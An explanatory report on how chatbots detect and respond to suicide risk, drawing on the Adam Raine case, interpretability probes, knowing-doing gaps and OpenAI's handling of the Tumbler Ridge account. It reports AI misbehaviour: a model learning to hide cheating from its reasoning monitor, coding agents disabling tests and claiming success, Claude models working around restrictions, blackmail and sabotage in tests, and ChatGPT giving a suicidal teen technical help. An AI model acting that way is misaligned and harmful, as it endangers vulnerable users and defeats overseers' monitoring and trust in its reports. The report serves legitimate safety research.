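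Cost gives companies another reason to prefer simple methods. The best language model in the Reddit test cost Krishnan and colleagues $1.05 per thousand posts. Rereading the entire conversation after every message would take 210 message readings for a chat of 20 messages and 45,150 for a chat of 300. At that price, the longer chat would cost about $47, though chat messages are usually shorter than Reddit posts.

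A classifier that uses little compute can select which items a language model should examine. Akpinar and colleagues cut their language model use by 97.1 per cent this way on a large set of ordinary conversations. But if the classifier judges each message alone, it may never pass on a series of mild remarks that the language model could have connected.

### Privacy, drift and missing outcomes

A detector that uses months of conversation must store some of the most sensitive things a person can disclose. Judd and colleagues note that people often turn to chatbots because chatbots feel private and free of stigma. If users learned that a company kept a lasting record of their suicidal thoughts, some might stop mentioning them, and the detector would no longer have that evidence. OpenAI consulted mental health experts on how long its safety summaries should influence the model, but its announcement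 did not specify a duration.

Akpinar and colleagues propose monitoring only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. In Adam's case, such a monitor would have had plenty to examine, because ChatGPT reportedly mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. It also told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", which comes close to their category of encouraging someone to replace human relationships. But their eight categories do not include suicide, and monitoring only replies would miss a user's disclosure if the chatbot didn't respond to it.

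Accumulated scores are also vulnerable to drift, a gradual mismatch between the data engineers used to set up a detector and the conversations it later receives, because small errors compound. In the illustrative calculation, if each of the six signals became only twice as likely in a user at risk as in other users, instead of three times, the final probability would fall from 52 to 8.8 per cent.

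A change of setting, such as a move to role-play, can cause such errors. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to judge conversations from Replika, a companion chatbot, and it flagged 26.7 per cent of replies for claiming a physical body. Many of those replies were apparently just narrating a character's actions. A suicide detector on a service such as Character.AI could make the same mistake.

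Someone who was suicidal in January may have recovered by June, so old signals should count for less over time. Discounting them too quickly would lose the earlier signals in a case like Alice Carrier's, while discounting them too slowly would keep flagging people who have recovered.

The hardest objection concerns the labels researchers use to train and test these systems. Krishnan and colleagues stress that their labels record a psychiatrist's judgement of a text, not what happened to its author. A detector that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce clinical opinion, which is a weak guide to who will die. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk, though many had known risk factors such as self-harm.

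Researchers would have to link people's chat histories to their later medical records to learn whether signals accumulated over a conversation predict suicide attempts better than signals in single messages. Companies would then have to keep the long, sensitive records that people who object on privacy grounds want deleted.

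## Did the model itself recognise the danger?

OpenAI's moderation classifier and ChatGPT itself seem to have reached opposite results on the night Adam Raine died. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations, and his parents say the classifier scored it at 0 per cent for self-harm. Shortly afterwards ChatGPT wrote to him, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it."

In one passage of their complaint, Raine and Raine present "I know what you're asking" as ChatGPT's response to the photograph, but their chronology shows that Adam sent two more messages first. ChatGPT responded to the photograph with praise and an offer of technical help. Adam then asked a question that strongly hinted at the purpose of the preparations, and ChatGPT gave a technical answer, adding that they could talk about "whatever's behind the curiosity". It wrote "I know what you're asking" only after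 he had stated the purpose.

The classifier's score therefore concerns a photograph, while the model's words concern a written statement. The parents give no score for the statement, which a classifier might well have flagged. They also don't say whether the classifier received the photograph alone or with Adam's accompanying text. Still, the model could draw on the whole exchange, so it is unsurprising that its words reflected the danger better.

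Conversely, a message can be plainly about suicide while the model's reply hardly shows it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. In a sample that over-represented posts it had refused to engage with, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, mentioned suicide or self-harm in only about half of its replies. A moderation classifier would probably have flagged most of those posts.

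### Four meanings of "recognise"

A model could detect the danger without mentioning suicide in its reply, or write "I know what you're asking" without understanding what the user meant. "Recognise" covers at least four abilities, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What would show it | Evidence from the death cases |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the danger | The right term in a reply | Strong: ChatGPT used the term "active suicidal ideation" |
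| Using the information later | A reply that depends on an earlier disclosure | Good for Adam's last exchange, patchy elsewhere |
| Representing it internally | A test of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | None in the complaints |
| Treating it as a reason to act | Replies that become safer as the danger grows | Mixed |

In the exchange of 10 March 2025, ChatGPT first wrote only of "suicidal ideation", then added the word "active" once Adam mentioned his preparations. The new label was more accurate but still too mild. Saltz and Leibowicz place preparatory behaviour beyond ideation, planning and intent, one step short of an attempt.

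ChatGPT acted on the danger in some ways but not in others. It told Alice Carrier that it would not help her die, but it stopped pressing her to call a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Question, Persuade, Refer, a scheme that trains members of the public to ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it. The quoted parts of ChatGPT's last message to Adam urge him to talk first but do not refer him to help, and they follow a technical answer that ChatGPT should never have given.

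Even clinicians find it hard to judge from a reply whether a chatbot recognised a risk. Judd and colleagues counted a reply as recognising risk only if it named the specific danger, so vague concern or a helpline number was not enough. They also reanalysed ratings from an earlier study that used the same criteria. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific source of help and 0.64 on whether it recognised the risk. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is therefore easier to check than any claim about what ChatGPT recognised.

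### Other explanations for ChatGPT's words

Language models learn from text that includes stories and forum threads in which one person confides in another. "I won't look away from it" may simply be a likely reply to a confession, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT recognised the danger. The details around it are harder to explain as stock sympathy. ChatGPT restated what Adam had described and mentioned a date he had earlier set for his death. Its change of label on 10 March also depended on what he had just added. ChatGPT could have been imitating human sympathy and still have recognised the danger, because representing that someone is suicidal helps a model predict what a sympathetic person would write.

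Another possibility is that ChatGPT believed it was helping with fiction. Before Adam said on 21 March that he was building a character, ChatGPT had allowed for two readings by offering help with a story and adding, "If you're asking for personal reasons, I'm here for that too." It accepted the fictional reading after one sentence from Adam, and the harmful answer that followed looks like a misjudgement about which reading was true. This explanation doesn't work for 11 April, because his quoted messages from that night contain no story and he had reported several attempts in the meantime.

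Adam's parents blame OpenAI's instruction to "assume best intentions", which they say "overrode every safety protocol" in the last exchange. The instruction could explain why ChatGPT praised the photograph and treated the next question as curiosity. It doesn't explain the final reply well, because a model that assumed an innocent purpose would have no reason to tell Adam that he didn't have to "sugarcoat" it. The parents argue both that ChatGPT acknowledged his suicidal intent and that its instructions made it presume innocence, and each claim may be right about a different part of the exchange.

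ChatGPT may also have lacked the earlier disclosures. The parents write that on 21 March it had the "full history" of Adam's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had turned the memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on, but the parents also describe it as saving only selected details. The model could have received a note about his interests and nothing about the exchange of 10 March. Missing context is a plausible explanation for the harmful answer on 21 March, but a much less plausible one for 11 April, given the date in the final reply. A log of the exact text the model received each time would show whether it had the earlier disclosures.

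The last exchange is the strongest evidence in Adam's case that the model recognised the danger and still gave help it should have refused. But it is a single exchange, and one side has quoted it with parts left out.

### When a model sympathises and then answers literally

Controlled experiments have produced a milder version of this behaviour. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes a test message in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a fact that has ordinary uses but could also help someone plan a suicide. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in Adam's case, replied with sympathy about the job and supplied the fact. When the researchers put part of a real therapy transcript before the message, GPT-4o recommended a mental health professional but still supplied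 the fact, even though its system prompt told it not to enable suicidal ideation.

Sympathy about a lost job shows only that the model recognised bad news, and the model may not have connected the two sentences. The recommendation to see a professional is better evidence that it detected a risk, though the therapy transcript alone could have prompted that advice.

The models in the experiment responded appropriately to messages suggesting suicidal ideation about 80 per cent of the time. Sixteen human therapists did so 93 per cent of the time, but their figure covers all five symptoms that Moore and colleagues tested, so the two are not directly comparable. Larger models were not always safer, since the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the requested fact while the smaller versions did not. The researchers wrote only two messages for each symptom, and they warn that these did not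 follow naturally from the transcripts.

Indirect wording probably causes models to miss danger. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compared simulated conversations about delusions in which the user either spoke openly or hinted. When the user hinted, the models' average score for enabling harm rose from 0.56 to 0.82, and their score for offering safety interventions fell from 2.89 to 1.55. If the models had recognised the danger equally well in both versions, the wording should have made less difference. Indirect wording could help explain how ChatGPT handled Amaurie Lacey's question, but Adam and several of the others were explicit.

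Even when a message is explicit, a model's ability to label the danger doesn't guarantee a safe reply. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested this by giving three jobs to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The model first sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none. Its agreement with four experts averaged 0.645, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.553. It then labelled about 2,000 more messages and, in separate runs without the labels, replied to each three times. Finally, it graded the replies on a five-point scale that the researchers designed with clinicians.

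GPT-4o-mini graded 1.14 per cent of its own replies to suicidal messages as harmful, or about 13 of 1,140. For messages about self-harm without suicidal intent, the figure was 2.88 per cent. In those few cases, the same model labelled a message as a crisis, answered it harmfully and then graded the answer as harmful. Its grades were within one point of human raters' grades 84 per cent of the time. But the labelling prompt defined every category, which made labelling easier than noticing danger unprompted. The experiment can't show whether the model represented the danger while it was generating the harmful replies.

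Goel and colleagues came closer to testing recognition and response separately. They gave models a list of the suicide-related themes that a classifier had found in each Reddit post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. With the list, the share of replies with at least one fault on a 29-item checklist rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39.4 to 56.7 per cent. If the models had been responding badly because they overlooked these themes, the list should have helped.

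The researchers also gave the models a response protocol written with clinicians. It significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across the eight models and three collections of posts. When the models received both the protocol and the list, 1.9 to 3.3 per cent of their replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

Labels made some models more likely to engage with a post, but did not improve how they engaged. On posts from X that annotators had marked as self-harm, the label reduced inattentive replies from Google's Gemma-3-27B but raised the share of replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services, from 13.6 to 63.2 per cent. An automatic label such as "this user may be suicidal" could therefore make a chatbot's reply worse if the product gives the model no guidance on what to do next. Sword Health's system avoids that problem by adding a protocol after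 it detects danger.

The experiment suggests that better recognition alone would not have fixed most of the faulty replies. But the results come from single posts, most of them probably so explicit that the labels added little to what the models had already detected, and another language model, GPT-5-nano, did the scoring.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model internally represents suicide risk with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. If the probe can separate suicidal from harmless messages using the activations alone, those activations contain information that distinguishes the two.

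In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four small open models. They measured success as the chance that a probe would score a random self-harm post above a random control post, so guessing would give 0.5. The best probes reached 0.92 to 0.97 on one collection of social media posts and 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which they think contained more figurative language. The signal was clearest in the last few layers of each model.

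Like ordinary moderation software, the probes missed metaphors and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A program that only counted words might also do well on posts that mention suicide explicitly, so a probe's high score doesn't show that the model represents a person in danger rather than just the topic of suicide. It also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it generates a reply.

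Researchers can test what information a model uses by finding a "direction", a pattern in its activations that goes with some property of the input or the reply, then strengthening or removing it and observing the effect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for how harmful a request is and another for refusing. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its internal classification of the request as harmful or harmless, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classifies as harmless.

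For Adam's case, the important question is whether the reverse also happens, with a model representing a request as dangerous but still answering it. This is possible if danger and refusal have separate directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds evidence for this possibility. In OLMo-3, an open model, the refusal direction had only a weak counterpart before refusal training (a similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Refusal therefore seems to be largely a later addition, which need not respond to everything the model represents.

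Other experiments suggest that a model's internal signal of harm is often weak when it gives a harmful answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set a threshold that 1 per cent of harmless prompts would exceed. In one group of harmful requests, the model's internal refusal signal exceeded that threshold for 94 per cent of the requests it refused and 27 per cent of those it answered. The internal harmfulness signal followed the same pattern. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitoring internal signals worked no better than relying on the model's own behaviour when both were compared at the same rate of false alarms. It also cites work by Karne, who attributes the overlap between refusals and internal alarms to explicit wording, which makes both more likely.

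If the same pattern holds for requests about suicide, many harmful answers come from models that don't strongly represent the danger, and a minority come from models that do. The wording of Adam's final exchange fits the minority better, but wording is an uncertain guide to a model's internal readings.

Adam's excuse about a fictional character raises the same issue. *HARC* (2026), which describes a method for training models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, found that attacks which trick a model into answering weaken both signals before it replies. The excuse may have done the same. If so, the model's representation of the danger weakened, and the failure was one of recognition after all. If the excuse weakened only the refusal signal, the model still represented the danger when it answered. The transcript would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart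 would require running the conversation through GPT-4o and reading its activations. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

Goel and colleagues built a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction still predicted well which suicidal disclosures the model would refuse to engage with. These refusals may therefore come partly from a mechanism meant for dangerous requests, even when the person is asking for support.

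Removing the direction almost eliminated those refusals. But in the sample of Reddit posts, the share of replies that named suicide or self-harm fell from 73.7 to 52.6 per cent, and the share of faulty replies rose from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent. Naming the danger seems to depend partly on the same direction as refusing. A company that suppressed refusal to keep a model in difficult conversations might accidentally make it worse at acknowledging why they are difficult, though nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-4o.

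### Written reasoning as evidence

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A line such as "this user may be planning suicide" would look like direct evidence that the model recognised the danger. GPT-4o answered without writing out its reasoning, so Adam's conversations contain no such lines, but they could matter in later cases.

However, the absence of such a line proves little. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it learned to hide its intention and often kept cheating. If a company penalised a model for writing about suicide in its reasoning, the topic could also disappear from the reasoning while still influencing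 the replies.

A note that does mention the danger is stronger evidence, especially if it cites details from earlier in the conversation. It would show that the model had labelled the risk before replying, though not how much the label affected the reply. Asking a chatbot afterwards whether it had realised someone was suicidal is far less reliable, because the model generates a new piece of text in response. ChatGPT's false assurances to Allan Brooks about human review show that a model can convincingly describe events inside a product that never happened.

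## Do language models elsewhere know the right action and not take it?

If ChatGPT recognised Adam Raine's danger and still gave him technical help, it showed a knowing-doing gap. Researchers use this term when a system states or internally represents the right answer or action but does something else. They have reported such gaps in simple games, medical triage and programming. If the gap is common in those settings, its cause is probably not specific to conversations about suicide.

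Some reported gaps between a model's judgement and its action may come from how researchers measure them. If researchers ask for the judgement in one prompt and the action in another, the answers can differ simply because the prompts are different. An experiment is more convincing when it takes both from a single response.

### Correct calculations and wrong choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used the same response to assess whether a model knew the right action and whether it took it. They tested Google's Gemma 2 27B on a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons without knowing the average reward for each. A good player divides its turns between the best button so far and others that might turn out better.

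A standard algorithm called the upper confidence bound, or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the button with the highest score. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. After ten turns, a button pressed six times with an average payout of 0.5 scores about 1.38. A button pressed once, with a payout of 0.3, scores about 2.45, so the algorithm presses the second button. It presses any untried buttons before all others.

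The researchers told Gemma to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 turns in each of 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct when it gave the right button the highest score, which happened 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.

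Different prompts cannot explain this result. However, the model mostly went wrong when its calculation favoured a button it had never pressed. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB algorithm. It seems to have had trouble exploring rather than a general inability to act on its reasoning.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a button and were rewarded for the payouts they won. Both models played better after training, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

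The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But their main results compare payouts and exploration before and after training, and do not recount how often the models calculated correctly and then chose wrongly. The models clearly made better choices, but it is less clear that they followed their own calculations more often.

### Stated values and chosen actions

People often fail to live by the values they profess, which psychologists call the value-action gap. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for a similar gap. They asked about 56 values in each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. They measured "knowing" by asking each model how far it agreed with a value, and "doing" by having it choose between two written actions, one expressing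 the value and one rejecting it.

Each model's stated values and chosen actions conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of 7,392 cases. If a model had answered "disagree" at random a quarter of the time in both tasks, its answers would have conflicted in 37.5 per cent of cases. The match looks poor on the study's main measure, with average F1 scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score counted matches on "disagree", which made up only 20 to 30 per cent of the answers, so a fairly small number of conflicts lowered it sharply.

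The different prompts could explain some of the remaining conflicts. The researchers averaged eight wordings of each question, which limits the effect of any one phrase, but rating a value and choosing between two descriptions are still different tasks. Each model's conflicts also ran mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 conflicts, the model rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in 903 of its 1,106. A model that agrees more readily in one format than in the other could produce this pattern without any conflict between its values and behaviour.

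The descriptions of actions add more uncertainty. A language model wrote them, and human annotators judged 88 per cent of a sample of 90 to be correct. The remaining 12 per cent is almost as large as the gap. One action that supposedly rejected loyalty was publicly criticising members of one's religious group over beliefs one disagrees with, which a loyal person might well do. The study is therefore weak evidence that models act against what they know, especially since choosing a description is not the same as acting.

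### Hazards that a probe finds and the answer misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical triage, which means separating urgent cases from routine ones. They gave it 400 short patient cases. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, two of them because of suicide risk.

The researchers measured "knowing" by training probes on the model's activations, as others have done for suicide risk. The best probe scored 0.982, where guessing would score 0.5. They measured "doing" by searching the model's written replies for words that signal urgency. By that count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 per cent.

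The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues describe is between the probe's score, which measures how well it ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, and the share of hazards caught. Because these are different measures, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how many hazards the model represented internally but left out of its answer.

The word search also missed some good replies because the model often wrote as if to someone other than the patient, for example advising them to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the share of hazards caught to 73 per cent and cut the number of misses from 79 to 39, so about half of the original misses were measurement errors.

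The probe's score may also be too high because the hazardous cases came mostly from one source. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and 66 per cent of those were hazardous. The rest were real patient messages, of which only 6 per cent were hazardous. A probe that could only tell the doctor's cases from the real messages would score about 0.83. The probes scored at least 0.954 at every layer, including the early ones, where the model has done little processing, so simple features of the text may account for much of their success.

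Even the better search found that the replies missed more than a quarter of the hazards. Some gap probably remains, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

The researchers then tried to use the internal signal to improve answers by altering a model's activations while it replied. They used Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, whose calculations pass through 33,732 named medical concepts. The table shows the best result for each method and, for the first method only, a random comparison.

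| Change to the activations | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off concepts linked to the hazard | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthening 20 features linked to hazards | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting one layer from "missed" towards "caught" | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
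| Similar shift at the layer where probes worked best | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The most successful method corrected about a quarter of the misses. Strengthening the hazard features did not change which hazards the replies caught. Basu and colleagues attribute this to later layers compensating for the change. They found those features with a tool trained on only the 400 cases, and they acknowledge that a better tool might isolate hazards more effectively. All the counts in the table rely on the original word search, so some of Qwen's 79 "misses" were adequate replies before any intervention.

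Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about research into models' internal workings. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they argue that the field mainly lacks good tests of practical usefulness, and propose judging a finding by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which would not require changing the model's behaviour. Like a moderation flag, the alarm would help only if someone acted on it.

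### Answers dropped under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. In a common test, the model answers a factual question and, if the answer is correct, the user objects without giving a reason. The first answer shows that the model "knew" the fact, so the test measures whether it keeps that answer after the objection.

Both replies come from one conversation, but a changed answer is not automatically a knowing-doing gap. An objection is some evidence of a mistake, and the first answer may have been a lucky guess. A fair test therefore also repeats the question without the objection. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly, then changes 5 of those answers when the user simply asks again and 30 when the user objects. Only the difference of 25 can be put down to the objection. (These numbers are invented.)

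Even those 25 answers could reflect a real change in the model's judgement. To rule that out, researchers could use a probe to test whether the model still represents the original answer as true after changing its answer. The case of Alice Carrier looks similar, because ChatGPT stopped urging her to call a crisis line, although there is no single correct answer to whether to press a frightened person again.

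### Agents that work around a restriction

Most models in the experiments on games, values and triage date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. More recent evidence comes mainly from agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In some, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Another agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user it had converted the tests successfully. Because the judgement and the action appear in the same session, differences between separate prompts cannot explain the mismatch.

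Such behaviour was uncommon. Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening oversight in 1.9 per cent of sessions in a public collection, and severe cases of overstating success in 1.8 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. These rates include agents that never wrote that they were doing anything wrong, so severe cases in which an agent wrote that an action was wrong and took it anyway are probably rarer still.

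Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and taking other actions it should not have taken, with minimal real-world effects in the cases found so far. A workaround doesn't prove that the model knew the right action, because it may not have recognised that the restriction applied.

In an investigation published in September 2026, Anthropic looked more closely at what models had recognised. Several Claude models had reached real computer systems during security exercises that their instructions described as simulated. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

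The difference in prompts suggests that working on the task changed how the model interpreted the evidence. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It gives a milder example in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business test after earlier describing the practice as unethical. In such cases the model's judgement may already have shifted in favour of the action, so it may not be ignoring a correct judgement.

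Anthropic also found signs that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not determine its actions. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Tests of its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements overstated its confidence or were inconsistent with its internal state.

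Safety tests can also make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model that misreads the purpose of a test may therefore break a rule it would follow in real use.

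### Why judgement and action could come apart

A model may use partly separate circuits, or pathways through its network, to judge a situation and to produce a response. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which fits this idea. The design of these networks fits it too. Each layer adds to a running set of numbers, which can contain information about a hazard that has little influence on the next word.

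The triage experiment only partly supports this explanation. Qwen's activations differed between the hazards it caught and those it missed, and a score based on that difference separated them at 0.814, on the same scale as the probes. The direction of the difference also overlapped with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases (a similarity of 0.50 out of 1). The model may therefore have represented the missed hazards less strongly, which would make some of the misses failures of judgement too. To show that two circuits exist, researchers would need to trace both and disable one without affecting the other.

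Training could also cause a gap between a model's judgement and its actions. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the reply or the action, whether or not it agrees with the model's internal judgement. A model can then learn good responses to familiar situations without learning to apply the same judgement in new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chats without tool use. In fictional dilemmas where the models could act, they sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage.

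Kutasov and colleagues think the models reverted to patterns from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was tied to a particular character and setting.

Competing instructions are another possible cause. A prompt can contain a task, a restriction and a long record of earlier behaviour, which all affect the output, so a model may make a correct judgement that has too little effect on what it does. In the button game, Gemma 2 2B often repeated whichever choice appeared most frequently in its input, even if that choice earned a low reward. Reinforcement learning reduced this from 70 to 35 per cent of choices when the input contained up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high when there were many more.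 A long chat full of agreeable replies might affect a chatbot in a similar way.

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the main problem is separate circuits, a clearer prompt may do little, and engineers would have to change the model itself. If it is competing instructions, removing or reordering them should help. In Anthropic's investigation, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. If the problem is gaps in training, a model should behave well in situations like its training examples and worse elsewhere until better training fills the gaps. The evidence for competing instructions and gaps in training is stronger than the evidence for separate circuits, but all three could contribute to the same failure.

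### Training that narrows the gap

Kutasov and colleagues tested the training explanation by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra examples. They measured how often it misbehaved on average across three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training examples | Size of the set | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
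| An AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the reply | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | Close to zero |
| The same advice without a final revision | Not stated | 19% |

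Explaining to the model why an action was right helped much more than showing it the action, which helped only a little. Advice to users was the most efficient training material, although it concerned the users' own decisions and never showed an AI acting. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and most of the benefit disappeared without a final revision in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

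Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice with guidance from the constitution, so it could explain how to handle a dilemma properly, yet it misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests. The experiment did not measure "knowing" directly, and the comparison is rough because the two prompts were very different. Still, training the model on its own best advice brought its actions much closer to that advice.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A company that trained a chatbot only on obvious crisis messages might similarly get excellent test scores without making the chatbot much safer in long or indirect conversations.

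Other methods generalised better. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the material looked nothing like the test. Anthropic also added tool descriptions to its existing safety exercises, and misbehaviour fell substantially even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, longer conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These tests measure what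 a model does, so a better result may mean that the model judges more accurately, acts on its judgement more often, or both.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to catch misbehaviour and to anticipate how training will affect it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now puts more effort into detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. This is more urgent with newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Schmied and Zhang could compare judgement with action because the models wrote down their judgements. If later models write down less, researchers will have to look for the gap between judgement and action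 in activations, where the triage experiment showed that a measurement can easily exaggerate it.

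## What happens when a company does act on a flag?

People who read a flagged conversation can recognise a danger and still disagree about what to do. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company banned the account without calling them. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar, who was eighteen, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

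In the suicide cases, the public record does not show that any OpenAI employee read the user's messages before the death. In this case, several people knew about the messages, so the failure came after the flag reached human reviewers.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The basic sequence is undisputed because OpenAI described it to Canadian ministers sixteen days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Reviewers then decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police.

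The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. A spokeswoman said the case did not meet the company's standard of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

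That standard works better for emergencies than for dangers that develop slowly. A user can write about violence for days without naming a target or a date, so a reviewer may find the risk credible but not imminent. The reviewers could have been right in June that no attack was imminent but still have misjudged the danger.

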